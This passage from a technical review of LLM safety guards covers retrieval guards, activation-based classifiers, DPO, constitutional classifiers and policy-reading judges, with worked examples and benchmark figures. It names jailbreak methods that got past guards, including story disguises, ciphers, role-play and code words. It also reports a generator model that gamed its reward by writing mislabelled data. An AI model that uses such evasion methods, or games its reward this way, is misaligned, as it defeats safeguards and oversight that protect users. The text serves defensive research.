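| ToxicChat | 0.638 | 0.622 | 0.689 |
| ToxiGen | 0.395 | 0.407 | 0.451 |
| Prosocial | 0.570 | 0.601 | 0.641 |
| Dynahate | 0.528 | 0.471 | 0.516 |
| Average, weighted by size | 0.557 | 0.563 | 0.600 |

Retrieval alone raised the average by only 0.006, much less than the improvement Meta reported. It lowered the score on Dynahate, a hate speech dataset, by 0.057. Guo and colleagues found that 71% of the contexts retrieved for Dynahate were misleading. They give the example of "I don't like the black color", which a search might match with a racist remark that uses nearly the same words.

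Most of the benefit came from training on bad matches. The researchers created these by changing the search settings, accepting looser matches, adding typing errors and having another language model write misleading examples. The third version was therefore trained on more text than the others, which may explain some of its advantage. Even so, a developer who wants to use retrieved examples in a small guard should probably train it to handle irrelevant ones.

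Guo and colleagues also trained ADRAG on a broader mix of data. It then matched or beat a fine-tuned model of the same size on all ten test sets, scoring about 0.02 higher on average. Lookup seems to improve judgement a little when both guards have had suitable training. But none of these comparisons tests the quick update that the bank needs. To test that, researchers would have to give one guard new examples to look up, train another on the same examples, and compare them on requests that neither had seen.

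### Finding the request behind a disguise

Jailbreaks are hard to catch by lookup because the disguise can take up most of the text. A question about hiding casino payments, placed inside a story about a novelist, may resemble other stories more than it resembles the same question asked plainly. *Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses past jailbreaks to work out what the user is asking for.

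Each record in their store contains a harmful question, a jailbreak made from it, an analysis and some guidance. When a request arrives, the system retrieves known attacks and uses them to infer the underlying question and the strategy used to hide it. If a user asks the bank's assistant for a story in which a character explains how to disguise a casino payment, a stored attack that also used a story could help a model recognize the strategy. The request is much easier to judge without the story.

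*RAD Database and Paper-Core Evaluation Data* describes a store of 10,991 records built from 892 harmful questions. Of these records, 1,995 use the rewriting attack PAIR, and others use PAP, which tries to persuade the model to comply. A language model helped write the analyses and guidance. The developer can cover a new jailbreak by adding records, without retraining anything.

Yang and colleagues report that their defence substantially reduced the success of PAP and PAIR attacks on StrongREJECT, the set of harmful requests that Cai and colleagues also used. The test questions did not overlap with the questions used to build the store, so the guard could not succeed just by finding the same question. However, the store already contained examples of both attacks. The result shows that the defence can recognize a known type of attack when it is applied to a new question, which is useful but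 easier than recognizing a new type of attack.

These guards also let the developer choose how strict the defence is. A bank could accept more false refusals in an assistant that can move money than in one that only explains its products. Yang and colleagues measured the trade-off between safety and usefulness at a range of settings.

They report low refusal rates on harmless requests that were counterparts of harmful ones, which is a demanding test. But there were only 313 of these requests, so if the guard refused 5% of them, the true rate for similar requests could easily be anywhere from 3% to 8%. This uncertainty matters because the store contains attacks but no harmless examples.

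*SafetyMem*, by Wang, Ni and colleagues, extends the idea by storing both attack patterns and rules drawn from past detection failures, much like the growing list of rules in Hu and Hooi's system.

### Adding a signal for strange text

A similarity search works best on attacks that resemble something in the store. Chang and Tsai (2025), in *FORTRESS*, combine it with a signal that needs no matching example. (Researchers have also given the name FORTRESS to an unrelated safety benchmark.)

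The additional signal is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. The model assigns a probability to each token, given those before it, and perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. For example, the perplexity is 20 if every token has a probability of 1 in 20, and 5,000 if every token has a probability of 1 in 5,000.

High perplexity helps detect the odd characters that GCG adds to a request, but it is much less useful against Skeleton Key or PAIR, because their wording is fluent. A harmless customer who mixes languages or pastes in code may also produce high-perplexity text. Chang and Tsai therefore adjust the weight of each signal for each request, using similarity to catch known patterns and perplexity to catch unfamiliar attacks. Their system uses a single language model with no fine-tuning for the task.

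FORTRESS achieved an F1 of 91.6% on nine safety benchmarks and ran more than five times as fast as leading fine-tuned classifiers. Chang and Tsai also found that adding data to the store improved performance without slowing the system. The results are strong for a guard that needs no training, but one F1 score for nine benchmarks cannot show how much of the protection against new attacks comes from perplexity.

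### Comparing activations instead of wording

*kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026), from Lancaster University and the AI security company Mindgard, keeps the labelled examples but compares activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads a request. The guard uses an ordinary language model whose weights stay fixed. Two requests with similar wording but different purposes may produce noticeably different activations.

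kNNGuard records the language model's activations for the last token at nine evenly spaced layers. It uses the last token because the model has read the whole request by then. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* gives the full calculation. At each layer, the software puts the activations on a common scale, finds the 13 nearest of the 100 stored examples, and weights each one by 1 ÷ d, where d is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The layer's score is the total weight of the unsafe examples among the 13 divided by the total weight of all 13.

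Suppose there are three neighbours instead of 13, with an unsafe example at distance 0.2 and two safe ones at 0.4 and 0.5. Their votes are 5, 2.5 and 2, so the score is 5 ÷ 9.5, or 0.53, and the close unsafe example narrowly outweighs the two safe ones.

Some layers separate safe from unsafe requests better than others. To measure this, the software takes the squared distance between the average safe and average unsafe activations, then divides it by the spread within the two groups. Layers with a higher ratio get more weight in the combined score.

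A small embedding model computes a second score from the wording of the request. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and kNNGuard treats its distance from 0.5 as its confidence. If one score's confidence is more than 0.1 higher than the other's, kNNGuard uses that score alone. If the activations score is 0.9 and the wording score is 0.4, the confidences are 0.4 and 0.1, so the result is 0.9. Otherwise, kNNGuard takes an average that gives more weight to the score with higher confidence.

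Mindgard's *kNNGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 87.4% for its guard across six areas. Llama Nemotron Topic Guard V1, fine-tuned to keep assistants on topic, averaged 82.7%, and Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, fine-tuned for safety, averaged 79.2%. But Mindgard tested the safety guard only on the areas relevant to it, and warns that the results are not fully comparable.

The average also hides a large difference between kNNGuard's scores for keeping an assistant on topic and for keeping it safe. It scored 99.1% on coding instructions, 99.3% on code outputs and 95.3% on medical prompts. If 87.4% is a simple average of the six areas, it must have averaged about 77% on the other three, which were general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads). That is slightly below the safety guard's 79.2%, though the two figures may not cover the same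 tests.

Mindgard's error figures, which add the share of harmless requests blocked to the share of harmful ones missed, show a similar pattern. Random guessing would score 100%. kNNGuard averaged 26.3%, but since its errors on coding and medical prompts were small, its total for the three security areas must have averaged near 50%. The safety guard's figure was 35.9%. kNNGuard looks excellent for keeping a coding assistant to coding, but these results do not show that it beats a trained guard at recognizing harm.

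The *Auditing* paper separately tests kNNGuard on Aegis-2.0, a dataset of harmful and harmless content. On short prompts, kNNGuard ranked a random harmful item above a random harmless one 81% of the time with one underlying model and 75% with another. Its activation score did much worse on long prompts. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) also describes guards based on activations as usually lightweight but less accurate than trained ones.

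kNNGuard's advantage is the speed of an update. Mindgard built a store from 100 examples in 7.95 seconds, compared with 6.97 hours to fine-tune the same model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The fine-tuning used far more examples, however. Processing all 13,854 of them for kNNGuard took 6.89 minutes, which is still about 60 times faster. The bank could have its first gambling examples in place almost immediately.

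kNNGuard needs no training of its own, but it depends on the training of the model whose activations it uses. In the tested set-up, each request follows an instruction to classify it, so the activations may partly reflect a judgement that the model already makes. Mindgard describes this instruction as optional but helpful for separating the two groups. If the model's training covered little about gambling scams, its activations would probably be less useful to kNNGuard, however well staff chose the examples.

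### What the store leaves out

The main objection to all these guards is that somebody has to find and label the right examples. *CARO* (2026) criticizes Class-RAG because it can only compare a request with stored examples, even when the nearest one is only loosely similar. *CARO* belongs to a line of work that trains models to reason by analogy, so that they can produce their own comparisons for unfamiliar requests.

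*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a guard that needs no training and bases its decisions on a library of past cases, but acknowledges that the results still depend on how accurate, complete, balanced and up to date the library is. A developer who moves the rules into such a library has to keep thousands of decisions consistent. If the bank changes its policy on gambling advertisements, it has to find every stored example that reflects the old policy.

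Retrieval can perform poorly even when labelled cases are available. Salinas-Medina and Liu (2026), in *RAG-Safe*, tested ordinary retrieval-based moderation with commercial tools and with open ones. They put each original and its paraphrases together in either the stored set or the test set, so the guard could not succeed by finding a reworded copy of the test item. Both systems caught only 44% of the unsafe content.

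This rose to about 56% with reworded examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe, a more varied set of retrieved cases, and a cut-off adjusted to miss less unsafe content. Overall accuracy stayed at about 66%. A classifier without retrieval behaved similarly, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the better examples and cut-off, and that a developer could get it from a trained guard too.

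## The case for training safety into the weights

A safeguard that works through the context has to retrieve or write useful text for every request, and sometimes it fails, as Class-RAG did when its store held nothing relevant. A model that learned its refusals in training doesn't need that text, so its safety training applies to every request and leaves the whole context window free for the conversation.

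Training can also generalize. If the bank stores 100 questions about disguising gambling payments, they help when a new request resembles one of them. If it instead trains the model on them, it adjusts weights that the model uses for all text, so what the model learns may carry over to requests that no search would match. How far it carries over depends on the training.

Trained refusals also stay with the model wherever it is deployed, although later fine-tuning for another purpose can weaken them. A separate guard, such as a filter, protects only the traffic sent through it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the AI company Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for 11 months of contractors' conversations with its models.

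### Learning from preferred and rejected replies

In the simplest form of fine-tuning, the model learns to copy good replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses bad ones. Each training item contains a request and two replies, one preferred and one rejected.

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant, "What should I call my poker deposit so the card block misses it?" The preferred reply is "I can't help you get a payment past the gambling block, but I can explain how the block works." The rejected reply is "Call it household bills and the block should miss it." DPO makes the first reply more likely relative to the second, using a frozen copy of the model from before this training as a reference. Halloran (2026), in *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gives the formula. For one pair, in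 slightly simpler notation, it is:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺|x) ÷ π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) ÷ π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

- x is the request, y⁺ the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected reply.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes reply y to request x. It is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens.
- π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model.
- log is the natural logarithm.
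- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive number, set by the developer, that controls how far the model may drift from the reference.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs. (Halloran's paper says to maximize it, which must be a slip.)

Here are invented log-probabilities for the poker question. Numbers closer to zero mean that a reply is more likely.

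| Reply | Reference model | Model in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred (refuses) | −20 | −17 | +3 |
| Rejected (helps) | −15 | −19 | −4 |

Before training, the two models are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. With the changes in the table and a β of 0.1, the sigmoid's input is 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 and its output is 0.67, so the loss falls to 0.40. With a β of 0.5, the same changes would reduce the loss to 0.03 and leave little to gain from further training, which is why a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

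The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. If the preferred reply's log-probability had fallen by 2 and the rejected reply's by 9, the loss would still be 0.40, even though the refusal had become less likely. The model might then write a third reply that nobody has checked, so the bank needs to read the model's replies as well as monitor the loss. The bank also needs pairs in which the refusal is the rejected reply, for example when a customer asks how to block her card in betting shops.

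An ordinary preference label records which reply someone liked better, and people may like an unsafe reply because it is useful. SafeDPO (Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses labels that mark replies as safe or unsafe, and adds an offset to the loss based on those labels. In the example, an offset of 1 would change the 0.7 to −0.3 and raise the loss to 0.85, so training would have to push the safe and unsafe replies further apart. According to Halloran, SafeDPO is more stable and produces safer models than Safe RLHF, an earlier method that uses the same labels but needs three rounds of training. In Halloran's own tests, DPO and SafeDPO both gave only limited protection against attacks worded to sound innocent.

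### Turning a prompt into weights

A developer with a prompt that works can use it to produce training data. In context distillation, which Anthropic researchers described in 2021, the developer trains a model to behave without a prompt as it does with one. The bank could write an instruction telling the model to help customers use the gambling block but not evade it. It would run thousands of customer questions through the model with this instruction, save the replies, and fine-tune the model on the questions and replies without the instruction.

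A more exact version copies the model's probabilities for each next token. If the model starts its reply to the poker question with "I can't" 90% of the time when given the instruction and 20% without it, training pushes the 20% towards 90%. Consistency training applies a similar idea to jailbreaks by teaching a model to treat a disguised request like the plain one.

Distillation copies the prompt's mistakes too. If the instruction makes the model refuse the betting-shop customer, the trained model will probably refuse her as well, unless the bank removes those replies from the training data.

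OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, trains a model to recall the safety rules and reason from them before it answers. It works in these steps:

1. The model receives a request together with the relevant rules, and writes out reasoning that refers to them, followed by a reply.
2. A second model, which can also see the rules, scores the results, and the developer discards the poor ones.
3. The developer removes the rules from the requests and fine-tunes the model on the remaining reasoning and replies.
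4. In reinforcement learning, a model that can see the rules rewards replies that follow them.

After training, the model can apply the rules without having them in its context. When the betting-shop customer writes, the model might recall in its reasoning that the rule forbids evading the block but allows using it. This could help with unfamiliar requests, since a request may fall under a familiar rule even if it resembles no training example. But if the bank changes the rule, the weights will still contain the old one until the model is retrained.

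Context distillation and deliberative alignment both train a model to keep the behavior that text in a prompt produced, even after the text is removed. A developer could therefore put a new rule in the prompt today and train it into the model later.

### Training a guard from written rules

Developers can also fine-tune language models as guards, an approach that Llama Guard, released by Meta in 2023, helped establish. Meta trained it on a fixed set of labelled conversations, and later developers have increasingly used language models to write the training data.

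Such guards can be small. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained one with 300 million weights in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*. It beat the best published F1 on two of four test sets, with 0.85 against 0.76 on WildGuard, but scored 0.62 against 0.81 on OpenAI's moderation data. The researchers also rewarded a second model for writing examples that were hard for the guard to classify. That model learned to write unsafe text for safe prompts and safe text for unsafe ones, which raised its reward but produced bad training data.

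Anthropic builds its training data from a list of rules that it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one for chemical weapons, which forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals but allows explanations of school chemistry. A model without safety training writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless replies. The researchers then expand this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and rewriting them as known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks, and add harmless requests from contractors to limit false refusals.

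They use this data to train two guards, one for requests and one for replies. The reply guard scores the reply after every token, so it can stop a harmful one partway through. In training, it learns to predict from each partial reply whether the complete reply is harmful.

Sharma and colleagues then invited outsiders to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. They had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and could win up to $15,000. An answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. None of the 113 submitted reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions, but the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on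 Claude.ai, far too much for a product.

On a sample of the participants' prompts, a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% and the ordinary safety-trained model to about 14%. Adding the request guard cut this to 2%, and using both guards cut it to 0.5%. Nearly all the protection against these skilled attackers therefore came from the trained guards. The sample probably understates what safety training does against less determined people, because participants had written the prompts to beat a safety-trained model.

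An improved version used smaller guards and a longer list of harmless categories. Sharma and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks that included disguises absent from its training. The attack success rate fell from 86% to under 5%, which is good evidence that a trained guard can handle unfamiliar disguises. However, all the attacks concerned chemical weapons, the subject of the guards' training. The researchers also set the guards' cut-offs to catch as many of the test jailbreaks as possible within limits on false refusals, which may have slightly inflated the result.

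The improved guards refused about 19 more of 5,000 ordinary conversations (0.38%), an increase that could be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. Running the guards added 23.7% to the computation required.

Sharma and colleagues also compared the trained guards with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they only prompted to act as a guard. They tried a plain instruction, an instruction to reason first, and 32 examples from the training data. The trained guards blocked more attacks, caused fewer extra refusals and cost less to run than any of these, even though they used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. This is strong evidence for training over fixed prompts, but weaker evidence for training over retrieval, because the researchers did not search for examples that matched each request.

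### Closing the gaps that attackers found

In February 2025, Anthropic opened the improved system to public attack for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. Anthropic did not update the guards during the week, though it could do so in a real product.

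Some of these methods worked because each guard read only half of the exchange. A reply about "water" looks harmless to a guard that hasn't read the request in which the user made "water" a code word for a nerve agent. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two guards with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. Attackers found fewer serious weaknesses, but the new guard needed 50% more computation.

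To reduce computation, the researchers used a lightweight guard to screen every exchange and sent only suspicious ones to a more computationally demanding guard. They then replaced the first guard with a linear probe, which scores an exchange using a learned weighted sum of the answering model's activations. The answering model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate guard with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion.

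Training the probe was harder because each label describes a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. The researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens to limit the effect of one odd word, and focused the training on the passages that looked most harmful. The finished system sends about 5.5% of traffic to a guard based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the guard's score with the probe's.

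In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Computing use is shown relative to that of the system with separate guards for requests and replies.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live traffic refused | Relative computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
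| Cheap guard, then expensive guard | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then guard | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a reduction in the classifiers' added compute to about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The safety improvement is less certain. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with about 3.7 expected at the rate for separate guards. This is encouraging but could be luck. The tests also used different answering models, and the later ones used different questions and prizes. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find some for the version with a low-compute guard and a high-compute one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

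Anthropic also says refusals fell 87% from the first system, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the separate guards had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of that fall did not come from the new design. Adding the probe slightly increased refusals, from 0.036% to 0.050%.

### Retraining a guard in a day

The main objection to training is that it takes too long when a new attack appears. In June 2026, the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 model after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the technique. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions after 19 days and the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier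 also flags more harmless coding requests.

Those false refusals are partly deliberate. Anthropic says it blocks a "safety margin" of mostly harmless requests in case they are dangerous, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The 19 days also included work with the government, so they are a poor measure of how fast a developer can retrain a guard.

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic could train models on the jailbreaks this method finds before outsiders discover the same weaknesses.

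Sangfor's system gives a better measure of speed, because the company has used it to update its guard since April 2026. An update can begin when security staff find a new jailbreak in customer reports, research papers or online forums. Sangfor also uses nearest-neighbour search to find unfamiliar subjects in customers' conversations that the guard may need to be trained on. Software measures how far each conversation's embedding is from its ten nearest neighbours in the training data, and marks the conversation if that distance is greater than it is for 99% of training items. When at least 30 marked conversations form a cluster, staff decide whether the cluster is a real threat.

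For a new jailbreak, language models identify how the attack rewrites requests, then apply the same changes to harmful and harmless requests in ten categories. For a new subject such as gambling, they write harmful requests on topics from poker to baccarat. They also write harmless requests, such as questions about how to discourage gambling, so that the guard cannot succeed by blocking the whole subject.

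The system checks each label against a description of the threat that staff have confirmed, and sends bad examples back for rewriting. The current guard then judges every remaining example eight times. The system keeps every example that the guard gets wrong at least once or judges with an average confidence of 80% or less, plus a sample of the easier ones. This leaves 50% to 70% of the original batch.

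Each update trains a fresh model on the examples kept from all rounds, which helps it keep detecting earlier threats. The new guard is ready for release if its F1 is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than 5 points on every earlier one. If the guard falls short, the system generates more data when F1 on the new threat is below 90 and uses reinforcement learning otherwise.

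Staff spend about two hours confirming a threat and preparing examples. Generating the data takes about five hours, checking it takes about three, and training on eight powerful graphics processors takes about six. Two of the six updates in the paper also needed reinforcement learning, which adds about eight hours.

The table shows F1 scores out of 100 on the six threats. Ming and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 3, which received no updates.

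| Threat, in order of update | Original guard | After its own update | After all six updates | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese rewriting | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 59.5 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 0.9 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 66.7 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 28.8 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 68.3 |
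| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 52.2 |

Later updates barely affected what the guard had already learned. Ming and colleagues built the test sets largely from cases that Sangfor's guard had got wrong, so the original scores would probably have been higher on ordinary traffic. Much of the text was in Chinese, which also put Llama Guard 3 at a disadvantage.

The gambling update raised the share of harmful gambling requests that the guard caught from 43% to 99% and cut false refusals of harmless ones from 18% to 1.5%, or about 6 out of 399. A bank with this guard could block questions about disguising casino payments without turning away many customers who want to stop gambling.

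General performance mostly held up. The clearest regression was on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where the score dropped from 77.8 to 73.8 with the gambling update. By the sixth update it had recovered to 76.8, just below the original guard's 77.0. Sangfor's release rule would not have caught a larger drop, because it covers earlier threats but not general benchmarks.

Ming and colleagues also tested the final guard on three sets of published attacks that used the same types of disguise but were not in its training data. It scored between 92 and 97. These sets contain no harmless requests, so the scores reflect only the share of attacks the guard caught, roughly 86% to 94%. The guard had still learned to recognize each disguise beyond Sangfor's own examples.

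Sangfor's guard generalized much less from one threat to another. Five updates on other threats raised its score on requests disguised as mathematics only from 58 to 69, and training on that disguise then raised it to 97. The reinforcement learning in the fifth update lowered the mathematics score from 73 to 69, while improving the guard's scores on every threat it had already trained on. Like a guard with a store, it can't defend well against a new kind of attack until somebody notices the attack.

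In its first two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little available text, because the models that write the training data were weak in that language. Staff had to take over. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it cannot yet learn from an attack that spans several messages.

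## Guards that apply a written policy read at each call

Sangfor's guard needed thousands of examples and most of a day to learn a new rule about gambling. A person could learn it from one sentence: "Don't help customers get gambling payments past the card block, but do help them use the block." Some developers want guards to work the same way. They keep the rules in text that staff can edit and rely on the guard's weights only to apply them. If the bank changed its policy on gambling advertisements, it would only have to rewrite a paragraph.

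A guard that reads its policy at each call works only if it follows the written policy even when that conflicts with its training. Some developers expect a general-purpose language model to do this without extra training. Others train a guard on a wide range of policies so that it learns to follow new ones.

### Retrieving the relevant rules

Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, tested a policy engine from their employer, Contextual AI. The engine retrieves passages from a written policy on hate speech, whereas Class-RAG retrieves labelled examples. A language model then reads the post and the passages, decides whether the post breaks the policy, and explains which rule applies. Contextual AI had trained this model to rely more on the documents it receives than on knowledge from earlier training, but had not trained it to recognize hate speech.

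The researchers started with HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases about seven groups. They then wrote 1,380 similar cases about Trump voters, homeless people and furries (people who identify with animal characters), and added these three groups to the engine's policy. They left the other systems unchanged. The table shows F1 scores.

| System | HateCheck | Three added groups |
|---|---|---|
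| Policy engine, with the groups added to its policy | 0.988 | 0.972 |
| OpenAI's moderation service, all categories | 0.925 | 0.968 |
| OpenAI's moderation service, hate only | 0.996 | 0.923 |
| Llama Guard 3, all categories | 0.936 | 0.597 |
| Llama Guard 3, hate only | 0.887 | 0.420 |
| Google's Perspective, hate only | 0.851 | 0.143 |

The engine's score barely fell, while Llama Guard's hate-only score fell by more than half. But Llama Guard was still using its default definition of hate, which a developer can rewrite in the prompt, so the test didn't measure how well it would have followed the new policy. OpenAI's service almost matched the engine without any edits, presumably because its other categories, such as harassment, cover many of the same posts. The scores also look better than they are because 77% of the new cases were hateful, so a guard that flagged everything would have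 scored 0.87.

Removing groups from the policy was a better test, because it showed what the edit itself did. The engine flagged 333 of the 354 attacks on Trump voters when they were on the protected list, and allowed at least 341 of the same attacks when they were taken off it. The results for the other two groups were similar. Class-RAG, by contrast, rarely labelled an unsafe prompt "safe" even when all its examples carried that label. A written policy may therefore be a better way to lift a prohibition. These groups were probably an easy case, though, because a model's ordinary training is likely to protect furries less firmly than religious or ethnic groups.

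The edits also affected how the engine handled groups that were still in the policy. With homeless people removed, the engine caught 85% of attacks on Trump voters, down from 94%. With furries removed, it caught 86% and flagged 25% of harmless posts about Trump voters, up from 15%. Willats and colleagues suspect that definitions in the policy overlap, but they did not test this. A bank that edits its gambling rule should therefore also retest its other rules.

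The paper's first results table also miscounts the hateful posts. It lists 2,529 caught and 171 missed, a total of 2,700, but HateCheck has only 2,563. Counts of 2,546 and 17 would fit that total and all the published rates, so the F1 of 0.988 is probably right. An independent test would still be valuable, because Contextual AI sells the engine and its paper includes an invitation for potential customers to get in touch.

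### Debating the rules before a verdict

Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, also use general-purpose models, but have them argue about the policy first. Their system judges a reply in these steps:

1. The software retrieves the policy passages most similar to the reply.
2. An "attacker" model argues that the reply breaks the rules or could lead to real harm.
3. A "defender" model argues that the reply complies, that an exemption applies, or that the information is easy to find or hard to use.
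4. After two rounds, a judge model scores the threat to the rules and the practical threat, each from 1 (low) to 3 (high).
5. The software adds the scores. A total of 2 or 3 means "safe", 4 means "borderline", and 5 or 6 means "unsafe".

Suppose the bank's assistant has told a customer how to label a poker deposit. The attacker could cite the gambling rule and argue that the trick takes no skill. If the judge gave 3 for the rule and 2 for practical harm, the total would be 5 and the verdict "unsafe". But a reply that clearly breaks a rule and does little practical harm, such as offering a forbidden discount, scores 3 + 1 = 4, which is only "borderline". A bank that forbids discounts would probably want to change this formula.

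CourtGuard, running on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, averaged 87% accuracy on eight safety test sets. WildGuard, a small fine-tuned guard, averaged 86%, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which OpenAI trained to read a policy, averaged 82%. On a separate set of hand-labelled attacks, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and CourtGuard performed about equally, at about 92% and 91%.

To test an unfamiliar policy, Suleymanov and colleagues replaced the safety rules with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism and used 100 edits, half of them vandalism. CourtGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b each judged 90 edits correctly, only four more than gpt-oss-20b acting as an ordinary judge. In another test, a legal expert agreed with CourtGuard on 31 of 33 privacy and copyright cases, but reviewing the system's own reasoning may have made the expert more likely to agree.

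The debate may matter less than the policy text. On the JailJudge test set, gpt-oss-20b was right 81.7% of the time in a version without retrieval. Debate over one safety policy raised this to 84.0%, and adding a second policy, from OpenAI, raised it to 88.7%. With Llama-3-70B, debate over the first policy alone scored slightly lower than the version without retrieval, and the improvement again came from adding the second policy. A second round of debate raised Llama's accuracy by about one point on this test but did not improve gpt-oss-20b's.

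### When guard training gets in the way

In *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) found that trained guards often apply a new policy worse than the general models they came from. They gave guards and general models the relevant policy in the prompt and tested them on two sets of requests. Aegis 2.0 uses ordinary safety categories like those the guards had trained on. FinancialRisk, from the financial data company Bloomberg, covers subjects such as financial misconduct and disclosure of confidential information. The table shows F1 for separating allowed from forbidden requests.

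| Guard and the general model it is paired with | Aegis: guard | Aegis: general model | Finance: guard | Finance: general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 2B, Gemma 2 2B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B, Gemma 2 9B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B, Granite 8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The general models were about as good as the guards on the familiar categories and better on all the finance comparisons in the table. (The paper's text gives Llama Guard's finance score as 0.62, not 0.65.) In a fifth pair, with only a billion weights each, the guard did slightly better than the general model. Liu and colleagues conclude that guards overfit, learning the training policies themselves and relying too little on the policy in the prompt.

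The guards did better at the harder task of naming which finance rule a request broke. Four of the five beat their general counterparts, although the paper says that general models consistently outperform guards on this task too. The guards' scores were still low, from 0.22 to 0.62.

To reduce overfitting, Liu and colleagues changed the policies during training. For some items, they deleted one to five categories and renumbered the rest so that the guard could not memorize the list. For others, they had a language model rewrite or add a rule that made a harmless request forbidden, so the guard could get the item right only by reading the policy.

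On Llama 3.2 1B, a very small general model, ordinary guard training gave a finance F1 of 0.71, and training with altered policies gave 0.83, well above Llama Guard 3 8B. Both versions scored 0.87 on Aegis. Repeating the ordinary training data to match the size of the altered-policy set didn't help, so the improvement came from the altered policies. A guard trained only with the rewritten rules flagged every finance request, so the rewritten rules weren't enough on their own. The method worked less well on Gemma 2 2B, which scored 0.81 before training and 0.80 after.

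Liu and colleagues altered policies to forbid harmless requests but never to allow harmful ones, a change they considered too error-prone to automate. When they deleted categories from the policy for a harmful request, they always kept at least one that the request broke. The guard was therefore trained on new prohibitions but never on a policy that allowed something it would normally block. A bank that wanted to let its investigators discuss fraud in detail would need to test that separately.

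### Training on thousands of policies

Training a guard on altered versions of one safety policy exposes it to a limited variety of rules. For *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) wrote about 500 rules by hand and used language models to expand them to 5,000. Many are business rules unrelated to ordinary safety, such as "Do not give discounts" or "Only authorize returns for orders placed in the last 60 days". They combined the rules into 40,000 policies and had language models write conversations in which an assistant either followed its policy or broke it.

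Labelling a long conversation against a long policy is hard even for a large model. The researchers therefore asked GPT-4o about one rule at a time, then marked the conversation as a violation if it broke any rule. DynaGuard, however, has to check all the rules together.

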